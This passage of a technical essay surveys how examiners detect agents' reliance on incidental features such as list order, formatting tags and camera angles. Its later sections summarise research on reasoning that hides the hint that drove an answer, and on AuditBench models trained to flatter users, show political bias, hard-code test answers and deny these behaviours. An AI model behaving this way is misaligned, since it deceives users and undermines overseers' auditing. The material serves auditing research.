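The simplest response is to accept the reliance. If a Pong agent will only ever play the built-in opponent, following that opponent's paddle does little harm. The gridlines in the published version of Beamrider may never move in a way that exposes the agent's dependence on them. Accepting the reliance is reasonable if the examiner states the conditions she tested it under and someone checks that those conditions still hold. For Pong, a program could monitor the correlation between the paddle and the ball and raise an alarm if it fell.

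One way to fix an unacceptable reliance is to remove the feature from what the agent observes. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and trained new agents without it. These agents played well both in ordinary Pong and with the opponent invisible. They could no longer aim away from the opponent, but they returned steep shots that were hard for it to reach.

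Deleting a feature is easy for a SCoBot because its input is a list of named objects. SCoBots did about as well as image-based agents, or better, on all nine games the researchers tried. However, the researchers took the list from the console's memory, a nearly perfect source that has no equivalent outside a simulator. They also trained SCoBots that kept the neural network instead of a decision tree, leaving out 5% of objects and adding random errors of a few pixels to the positions. Only the Kangaroo agents became noticeably worse. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds SCoBots from components that learn without labelled examples, which could make the approach more widely usable.

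A list of objects doesn't prevent every kind of shortcut. On the HackAtari variations, SCoBots had the smallest overall loss of any agent, about 20%. Colour changes had little effect on agents that work from objects, but these agents still did much worse on most variations that changed the gameplay.

Removing the feature is unsuitable if it also has a legitimate use, as the oxygen meter does in Seaquest. The examiner can instead randomise it so that it no longer predicts what it used to. For Pong, that would mean freezing the opponent in some training games but keeping it visible in all of them, so the agent could still learn to aim. A small amount of variation may be enough, as it largely was in CoinRun. Randomising a feature requires control over the training environment, and it breaks only the correlation that the examiner thought to target.

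Another option is to constrain the policy without retraining it. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) does this with LEGIBLE, a method that looks for sensible habits an agent has learned in only some situations.

1. Record several hundred episodes and extract simple rules that describe the agent's choices, such as "avoid going north if there is a wall to the north".
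2. Generalise each rule using a known symmetry of the game. In Pac-Man, rotating the rule produces versions for the other three directions.
3. Make the agent follow each family of rules and check whether its reward rises.
4. Combine the families that help.

If enforcing a family raises the reward, the agent had probably failed to apply its own rule in equivalent situations. In the Pac-Man games, between 8% and 16% of the families revealed such a weakness. These are some of the average rewards after the final step:

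| Environment | Original agent | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small maze | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Pac-Man, full-sized maze without capsules | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Fast highway driving | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Road intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

Doubling the training time barely helped the Pac-Man agents, so more of the same training may not remove a weakness. But a higher reward under a rule doesn't prove that the rule explains the weakness correctly. In three of the five driving environments, sets of randomly generated rules revealed weaknesses more often than sets of symmetrical rules. Those agents may have been so weak that many different restrictions would help.

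Tappler and colleagues were looking for failures to generalise, not for incidental features, but a similar constraint could apply to the gridlines. If the lines are irrelevant, the agent should act the same wherever they are. A program could enforce this by showing the agent each screen with the lines in several positions and averaging its action probabilities. In the invented test, averaging 0.95 and 0.60 would give a probability of 0.78 for moving right in both cases. The agent would no longer rely on the lines, but it would dodge less reliably in the ordinary game, because the constraint would not teach it how to dodge without them.

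To stop relying on an incidental feature, an agent usually needs retraining on situations where the shortcut fails, or with a different reward. Delfosse and colleagues gave their Kangaroo agents an extra reward based on their distance from the joey, and the agents then climbed up and completed the level. Rewards for language-model agents can similarly depend on whether a tool was necessary. A new reward needs as much checking as the original, since the agent may find an unintended way to earn it too.

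### Testing again after a repair

A repair can shift the agent's reliance to another feature. For example, an agent that can no longer see the scoreboard in Sonic could start relying on the clouds. If the agent still scores well after the repair, it may have learned the task or found another shortcut, and the score alone won't show which.

The original test can also become too easy after a repair. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' input, so making the opponent invisible no longer changed anything the agents could observe, and any repaired agent that could play ordinary Pong was bound to pass. A more informative test would change something the agent still uses. For instance, HackAtari can make the ball drift in various directions, which would help show whether the agent follows the ball or has memorised its usual paths.

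It also helps to reserve some variations for testing the repaired agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* warns that agents may overfit to HackAtari's particular changes as the benchmark becomes popular. An examiner who randomly shifts the gridlines by up to four pixels in training should also test larger shifts and changes to the lines' speed and spacing.

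Finally, she should repeat the open-ended search as well as the test for the old feature, because a retrained agent may use different features. If its score in the ordinary game has fallen, she should also check whether the old feature had a legitimate use that she missed.

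## Running the search on language-model and robot agents

A language-model agent reads requests, web pages and program output, and acts by writing text that other software carries out. Incidental features of its environment can include list order, formatting and the wording of a request. For a robot, they include the camera angle and an object's usual position.

Text is easy to change, and an examiner can often edit a prompt more precisely than an Atari screen. But she rarely controls everything the agent encounters. She can't reset a live website to an earlier state, and with a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand after every trial. Companies that sell access to language models also usually withhold the training data and the weights.

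### Searches that the question doesn't need

*Spurious Tool Use* tests whether training can make an agent choose tools based on irrelevant formatting. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems, where running code helps. In each training run, they added one cue to every question of one type. For example, they put the tag WEB_INDEX_742 at the start of the factual questions. The tag itself has no bearing on whether a question needs a search.

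Their definition of a spurious correlation has two conditions. For a question x, a cue a and a tool T,

π(T | x, a) ≫ π(T | x)

P(correct | x, T) ≤ P(correct | x, not T)

The first condition is that the agent relies on the cue when the question is held fixed. The second is that the tool gives no advantage on that question. The tool doesn't have to do harm, because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. A reward for correct answers therefore doesn't discourage the search.

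To measure reliance, the researchers posed each test question with and without the cue and subtracted the two rates of tool use. These are the results for the WEB_INDEX tag on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the agent had not trained on:

| Agent | Searches with tag | Searches without tag | Accuracy with tag | Accuracy without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
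| Trained without the tag | 1.5% | 0.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Trained with the tag | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Trained with the tag and a new reward | 0.2% | 0.2% | 92.8% | 88.8% |

In the third row, the tag raised the search rate by 40.1 − 0.9 = 39.2 points. The control agent in the second row, trained on the same questions without the tag, searched 1.4 points more often when it saw the tag, so training with the tag accounts for about 38 points of the increase. Accuracy differed by only 1.4 points between the two versions of the questions, so an examiner who tracked only accuracy would have had little reason to investigate.

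Two other cues caused needless searches. A tag reading REFERENCE raised the rate by 20.1 points on GSM8K, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags raised it by 9.5. On harder maths problems like those in training, the increases were 7.7 and 21.7 points respectively.

Cues associated with programming, such as the header of a notebook cell, had no comparable effect when the researchers added them to the maths problems and tested for needless Python use on factual questions. The largest difference was 5.2 points, and even an agent trained without that cue showed a difference of 4.1. The researchers suggest that a shortcut to Python may not have formed because the agent never learned to use Python well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths.

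The programming cues might also have been weaker for some other reason, so the researchers swapped the cues between the two tasks. Programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. Search cues on the maths problems changed Python use by between −1.2 and +2.2 points. A cue seems to affect tool use only if the agent can use the tool and the cue suggests it. The untrained model barely reacted to the tags until training rewarded searching. But the researchers did not vary skill alone. A more direct test would train the agent until its maths improved and then look for the Python shortcut again.

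They used the answer-tag instruction as the cue and varied how reliably it predicted the tool. When 100% of the training examples with the cue involved searching, the effect on the harder maths problems was 21.7 points. The effect fell to 11.7 points at 80% and disappeared at 70%. CoinRun agents needed far fewer counterexamples, since moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced their error.

The new reward in the table's last row penalises needless tool calls directly. A second language model sees the question, the tool and what the agent typed into it, and judges whether a competent model could answer without that tool. Each unnecessary call costs 0.5:

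total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

A correct answer therefore earns 1 with no needless calls, 0.5 with one and 0 with two. This reward cut the effect of all three search cues to 0.3 points or less. Developers can use it without knowing what the cue is, as long as they know which decision to supervise. But the published results for the repaired agents cover only maths, where the right number of searches is close to zero, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have looked just as good.

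The experiment shows that such a shortcut can form, but not how often one forms in practice. The researchers invented the cues, trained one small model for 30 steps on 1,000 examples and used a single random seed for each run. Ordinary training data may rarely contain a cue that predicts a tool 80% of the time.

### The first item on the page

List order is an obvious feature to test in agents that shop or search, because every page has to put something first. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Each agent picked one product per page.

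They then fitted a model that gives each product j a score Uⱼ, which adds up the contributions of its position and its other attributes. The probability of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

For GPT-4.1, the top row contributed 1.045 and the first column 1.122, while the bottom row and fourth column counted as 0. If all eight products were identical, the one in the top left corner would be exp(2.167), or 8.7, times as likely to sell as the one in the bottom right. The same calculation for three agents gives these probabilities, where an agent indifferent to position would choose each product 12.5% of the time:

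| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Bottom row, fourth column | 5% | 4% | 12% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data with no page layout, so it doesn't come only from how they process images. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so an examiner has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

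A product's position carries no information when the shop's listings are shuffled, but in a real shop the ranking may reflect popularity or relevance, and a sensible buyer could use it when other details are missing. Position can also be a harmless tie-breaker between equally good products. The examiner can distinguish a tie-breaker from a harmful habit by comparing the agent's choices among similar products with its choices among dissimilar ones.

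*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 17 models. Its software intercepts web pages and edits them before they reach the agent, which gives an examiner some of the control they would have in a simulator. The agent opened two product pages and put one product in its basket. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose a product when it viewed that product first. Negative numbers mean the model favoured the product it viewed second.

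| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| People | +4.0 | – | – |

Product order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro more as the products became more alike, as we would expect if the model used order mainly to break ties. GPT-5 showed an order effect only when the products differed. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of rating or price, which is a serious fault in a shopping assistant. The order effect in humans, measured in 30 people who made 50 choices each, was too small to distinguish from zero.

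Agents that choose between software tools can also rely on the order they are listed in. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), listing a tool first raised its share of selections by 72 percentage points in two small OpenAI models when the tools had identical descriptions. Order mattered most when the descriptions gave the agent no other basis for choosing.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about invented people and events. The first page of search results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. They varied only whether the right or the wrong document came first. Putting the wrong one first increased wrong answers in nine of ten models, by 7.6 to 66 points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses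 were missing to determine even the direction of the effect.

| Model | Increase in wrong answers | Trials where it declined to choose | Wrong after opening the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 points | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 points | 8% | 69% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 points | 89% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 points | 21% | 66% |

(The last column covers only trials with the wrong document first.) The same habit can have different causes. Opus 5 made its mistakes when it answered without opening the right document, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened it and still gave the wrong answer. GLM-5 may show a small effect only because it often declined to answer.

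The task made ties likely because three tool calls let an agent search once and open two documents, which left it with one source on each side. It couldn't discover that three documents in the collection supported the right answer and only two the wrong one. When Xiao and Yu put all five in the prompt, they detected an order effect in only one model. They caution that this version also gave the agents more evidence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of searching. Still, an agent that can't tell which source is right should say so, and most of these models instead chose based on order at least some of the time.

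Shuffling the order can hide the problem if the examiner looks only at averages. In a balanced test, an agent that always takes the first product will choose each product half the time, just like an agent with no preference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn about this and about cues so strong that the agent nearly always follows them. Their remedy is to raise the price of the product with the cue until the agent chooses it only half the time. If an agent is equally likely to buy headphones with a "best-seller" label at $115 and identical headphones without it at $100, the label is worth a 15% price premium. Six cues that each drew at least 95% of choices at equal prices had premiums ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%.

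An agent that favors certain list positions in one task may not do so in another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose songs from randomly ordered lists of titles. Most models showed little preference for early positions, and less than people did.

### Objects moved from their usual places

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that objects are moved so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

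They moved the objects further and tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the objects were more than 0.2 simulator units from their original positions, and for π0.5 at about 0.4. Failure alone could mean that the new position was unfamiliar or harder to reach. The arm's path is better evidence, because the arm often went to where the object used to be. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, the robot closed its gripper on empty air at the bottle's usual spot.

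An object's current position is task-relevant, while its usual position is incidental once the robot can see where the object is. The two match throughout training, like the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, so the examiner has to make them differ.

The models seemed to cope well when Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions or changed the objects' appearance. However, a model carried out nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx", and picked up a can of soup that had replaced the salad dressing. A robot that ignores its instruction will pass any test that only rewords the instruction. The examiner therefore needs a second test in which the instruction asks for something different, so the movement ought to change.

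Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace such shortcuts to how researchers assemble training data. Large robot datasets combine smaller collections from different laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. The camera's view can then indicate which task to perform. For two collections that share no tasks and no viewpoints, they measure the link between task features u and incidental features v as

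Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of u and v within each collection. If each collection has one object position and one camera angle, C is 0 and the link is 1, the maximum. With four equally common positions and four equally common angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. Even then, the camera angle still reveals which collection an image came from. The measure falls because there is more to predict within each collection, so only examples that the collections share can break the link completely.

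They tested this on a real arm with two cameras. They trained π0 to follow one instruction with the view from the first camera and a different instruction with the view from the second. When they gave it the second instruction with the first camera's view, it often carried out the first instruction. Only the camera changes in this comparison, so it directly measures how much π0 relies on the camera view.

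| Training data | Score for following the camera instead of the instruction | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Filming a third object from both cameras removed the shortcut, although it gave the robot no new examples of the first two objects. More variety doesn't always help. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles in simulation from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, another model's success in unfamiliar combinations dropped to zero. They acknowledge that they haven't identified which features the policies trained on the largest datasets rely on.

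Newer models still depend on layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results on LIBERO-Plus, which changes seven things, including lighting, camera angle and object layout. π0.5 succeeded 84.6% of the time overall, far better than its LIBERO-PRO results might suggest, but an average over all seven changes can hide a weakness in one. The paper's own model scored 88.1% with sensor noise but 67.3% with altered layouts.

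*RageVLA* (2026) addresses the problem in training by placing every object and fixture at a random position and orientation. As objects moved further from their usual places, the trained policy's performance declined much more slowly than that of π0.5. When the researchers changed the object positions supplied to the policy but left the scene in its original layout, the robot's behaviour changed. This is evidence that the policy uses those positions, which success in the original layout could not have shown.

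### Whether the agent's reasoning mentions the cue

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, so an examiner may be able to find the cue by reading it. To test this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 result in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

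Later results depend heavily on which text the examiner reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares the reasoning a model writes for itself with the answer it gives the user. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning but in none of its answers. Two other models each acknowledged it in 97.8% of their reasoning, but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. These were the most extreme cases, but they show that an examiner who can read only the answers may learn very little.

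The figures also depend on the grader. Across all the models in *Lie to Me*, one automatic grader judged that 69.7% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, while another method gave 82.6%. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as acknowledgment. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) requires the model to say that the cue affected its answer, not just mention the cue. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models acknowledge a direct suggestion more readily than an answer in the question's metadata. That is discouraging for this search, since list order and formatting tags are more like metadata than direct suggestions.

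*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to testing a model's reasoning by whether it mentions the hint. A model may mention the hint only in a final check, after settling on an answer, and reasoning that omits the hint may still describe real steps towards the answer. The experiments used small models, but the objection applies more widely. Even so, an accurate account that omits the hint leaves out the part that matters to an examiner.

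A model's reasoning can also stay much the same when its conclusion changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares runs in which a model reached opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning steps were very similar, and GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly more when its answer changed.

Experiments on the reasoning can find influences that reading it would miss. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model at different points in its reasoning and records how the distribution of answers changes. Suppose 20 of 100 continuations choose the hinted answer when restarted just before a certain sentence, and 60 of 100 do when restarted just after it. That sentence has moved the model towards the hinted answer, whether or not it mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counts the reasoning steps that affect the answer.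 Adding a cue sharply reduced their number, even when the model would have given the same answer without the cue. An examiner could look for such a drop as a sign that something outside the reasoning is deciding the answer.

An agent's written reasoning is most useful early in an investigation, when it can suggest a cue that nobody had considered. The investigator should then test the cue by changing it, as she would test a bright patch on a saliency map. She should shuffle a list even if the reasoning never mentions its order. Many robot policies produce only movements, so they have no written reasoning to examine.

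### Which steps carry over from games

The central test, changing one feature at a time, carries over almost unchanged, but other steps need substitutes.

| Step with a game-playing agent | Language-model agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| List what training held constant | Vary order, format and wording routinely, because the training data is usually secret | Compare cameras, rooms and tasks across the training collections |
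| Blur parts of the screen | Delete or replace one passage at a time | Blur or cover parts of the camera image |
| Edit the game's state | Edit the prompt, or intercept pages before the agent reads them | Use a simulator, or move objects and cameras by hand |
| Edit internal activity | Possible only with the weights | Possible only with the weights |

Deleting passages has the same weaknesses as blurring. For example, the order of the passages is not a property of any single passage, so only rearranging the text will reveal its effect.

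The control for unfamiliar images also has an equivalent in text. Xiao and Yu tested whether a record of failed searches makes an agent persist with a bad approach. Because such a record also makes the prompt longer, they compared it with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. An agent built on the model Qwen3-Next changed its approach in 100% of trials with no record, 87% with the irrelevant record and 23.5% with the record of failed searches. Having any record of that length accounted for 13 percentage points of the 76.5-point fall, and the failed searches themselves accounted for the other 63.5.

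A language-model agent leaves a log of its searches, page visits and tool calls, so an examiner can often find the stage at which a cue takes effect, as was possible with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model samples its output at random, she should repeat each version of a prompt. But many different questions provide more information than many repetitions of a few, just as frames from many episodes provide more than the same number of frames from one.

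For physical robots, the number of trials is the main limit. With 20 independent trials in each condition, success rates of 0.2 and 0.75 would differ by 0.55, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.81, which is enough to confirm a large effect. But if the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with each camera, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.27 to 0.27, so the examiner could not rule out that changing the camera lowers the success rate by 0.25.

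## Checking how often the search finds what nobody planted

When a search finds nothing, either the agent doesn't rely on incidental features or the method missed that it does. To judge which is more likely, an examiner needs to know the method's detection rate and false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of agents with an unplanned reliance that the method catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of agents without one that it flags.

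Suppose that 10 of 100 agents have an unplanned reliance, and that the method finds 40% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a reliance | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Agents without one | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| All agents | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 22 alarms are real. Of the 78 agents with a clean result, 6 have a reliance that the method missed, so a clean result lowers the chance that an agent has a reliance only from 10% to 7.7%.

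False alarms take time to check, but the examiner can clear most of them by changing the suspected feature and watching the agent, whereas nobody follows up a miss. Raising the detection rate to 90% would lower the chance of reliance after a clean result to 1.4%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2% instead would lower it only to 6.4%.

### Planted shortcuts and their limits

To measure these rates, researchers need agents whose dependences they already know, so they usually plant a shortcut, like the hint pixels at the top of the Atari screen. But the network may not use the planted cue. In the tool-use experiment, for example, the notebook header didn't make a language-model agent run needless Python code.

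Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked whether each classifier relied on an added signal before testing any explanations. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the signal to images that the classifier had put in other classes and recorded how often its answer switched to the signal's class. They counted a classifier as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. The normal classifiers are needed to measure false alarms.

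This kind of test has a weakness: the examiner often knows what sort of thing to look for. Planted cues, like the hint pixels, also tend to be easier to spot than unplanned ones. Suppose the method in the invented example finds 90% of planted cues but only 40% of unplanned ones. An examiner who used the first figure would estimate a 1.4% chance of reliance after a clean result, when the actual chance is about 8%.

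### People looking for a faulty player

Olson and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states could help 60 non-experts pick out the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Half saw counterfactual states, and the other half saw real screens retrieved from recorded play. The table shows how many chose the right agent.

| Explanation | Before seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
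| Counterfactual states | 57% | 90% |
| Retrieved real screens | 63% | 47% |

After seeing the counterfactual states, 60% also named the exact fault. The fall in the second row is about five people out of 30, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the retrieved screens helped.

The sign of the fault, a ship that never moved, doesn't seem to depend on one particular generator. In *GANterfactual-RL*, a newer generator also left the faulty agent's ship in place, even when the requested action was the opposite one, but with a normal agent it sometimes changed the ship.

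However, Olson and colleagues told the participants that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor and gave them four objects to choose from. An examiner looking for an unknown unknown has no such list and doesn't know whether there is a fault. The faulty agent also ignored something relevant, which is the opposite of relying on something incidental. Its fault showed up as an object that stayed still, whereas reliance on a gridline would show up as a line that moved, possibly along with several other things.

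In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps from log to log across a river. One agent played well. Another could see cars from too far away, which made it overcautious. The third received such a large penalty for drowning that it never tried to cross the river.

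A program selected short video clips of each agent in 11 different ways, for example by choosing situations it met often or rarely. The researchers described the agents as players and asked 82 people, of whom they kept 77 for the analysis, how good each player was and where it needed practice. They then measured how far people's ratings of the three agents, relative to one another, differed from the agents' actual performance. In these results, 0 means a perfect match and 1 the greatest possible difference:

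| Clips shown | Can it reach advanced levels? | Does it need help? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The clips people saw heavily affected what they learned. Mixing frequent and infrequent situations worked well for these comparisons, but no selection of clips gave an accurate picture of every agent. People thought the agent that feared water needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was jumping onto the logs. They were most confident after watching a single continuous sequence, although other selections often gave a more accurate picture.

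The study also shows that the right answer can be hard to define even for a planted fault. Sequeira and Gervasio compared people's answers about where each agent needed practice with the places where it died. The agent that avoided water never jumped into the river in 2,000 test games, so by this standard it needed no practice there, and a participant who correctly diagnosed its problem would have scored lower.

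### When nobody mentions the signal

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on their classifiers by comparing each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal. The table shows the results for gradient maps of images with a hospital tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images normally score well below 0.1.

| Images | Classifier that relied on the tag | Normal classifier |
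|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier relied on it. For the dog photographs, the normal classifier's maps were slightly closer to the ideal. One likely reason is that some saliency maps tend to highlight sharp edges, such as a tag's. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

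A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so an examiner who inspects only untagged images has little chance of finding it. The maps for untagged hand X-rays did differ between the two kinds of classifier, with a similarity of only 0.37. But she would need a normal classifier for comparison, and even then she couldn't tell from the difference that a tag was responsible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may help to detect unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

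Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Reliant, no warning | Reliant, warning |
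|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad is a saliency map that averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the reliant classifier. TCAV scores concepts that the examiner names, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects the right concept.

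Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without the warning. That is slightly harsh, since SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower those people's median rating of the reliant classifier by a point compared with the normal one. But a rating of 3 is only a vague doubt and doesn't mean the person found the signal. These results cover image classifiers and the methods available in 2022, so they don't show how newer tools perform on agents.

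### Flaws in a planning agent

Researchers can let people search a trained agent for faults that nobody planted. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Beyond Value* with an agent for Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two sides send troops along two lanes to attack each other's bases. The agent plans by predicting how the game will look after each possible purchase of buildings. An examiner writes a rule about what those predictions should never contain, and a program finds every violation.

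The agent's developers first tried this on a single game the agent had lost. A base cannot regain health, but the enemy's top base did so in 26,540 of the 103,520 predicted steps, about a quarter. The agent had won 80% to 90% of its games against several opponents, so the problem was hard to see from its win rate.

Lam and colleagues then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had studied reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. Each had a two-hour session, including a 30-minute tutorial. Together they wrote 126 rules, of which 98 followed from the game, 12 were usually true and 16 were mistaken. About two thirds of the usable rules were original, not variations on the examples the students had seen.

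Twenty-two of the rules concerned symmetry. For example, swapping the top and bottom lanes should swap the agent's predictions. An examiner can use a rule like this to find a dependence on an incidental feature she didn't suspect, because she only has to know what shouldn't matter.

The study is good evidence that people can find flaws nobody planted, but it can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many flaws the agent has. A wrong prediction also may not change the agent's action. The method only works on agents that plan with states a person can read, which excludes MuZero and therefore the Beamrider agent.

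The students' results give a rough idea of how much one person might miss. Lam and colleagues sorted the usable rules into 15 kinds, and the average student's rules covered only 6.7 of them. A single examiner would therefore have missed over half of the kinds the group thought of.

Two examiners who work separately can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second examiner found half of the first one's flaws, so she may have found half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 20. Together they have found 16, so they have missed about 4. The true number missed is probably higher, because both examiners tend to find the easy flaws.

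### Investigators with and without special tools

A language model can also act as the investigator, which lets researchers repeat the same search many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

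| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an internal edit meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the middle three rows, another language model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

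Tools that read or edit the network's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Even at their best, they did worse than the tools that supplied varied inputs.

The investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming tests, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding and puzzles. The investigator also followed false leads when the honesty edit made models confess to misconduct they hadn't learned.

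One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles reliance on an incidental feature. The model gave only positive feedback to users who were researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the feedback for users from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A similar approach could help find unknown cues in other language-model agents, because the inputs a model generates may reveal what its training data had in common.

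AuditBench probably overstates how well the same investigator would do in an open search. The investigator was told that the model had a planted behaviour, and it was allowed ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. However, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the internal tools.

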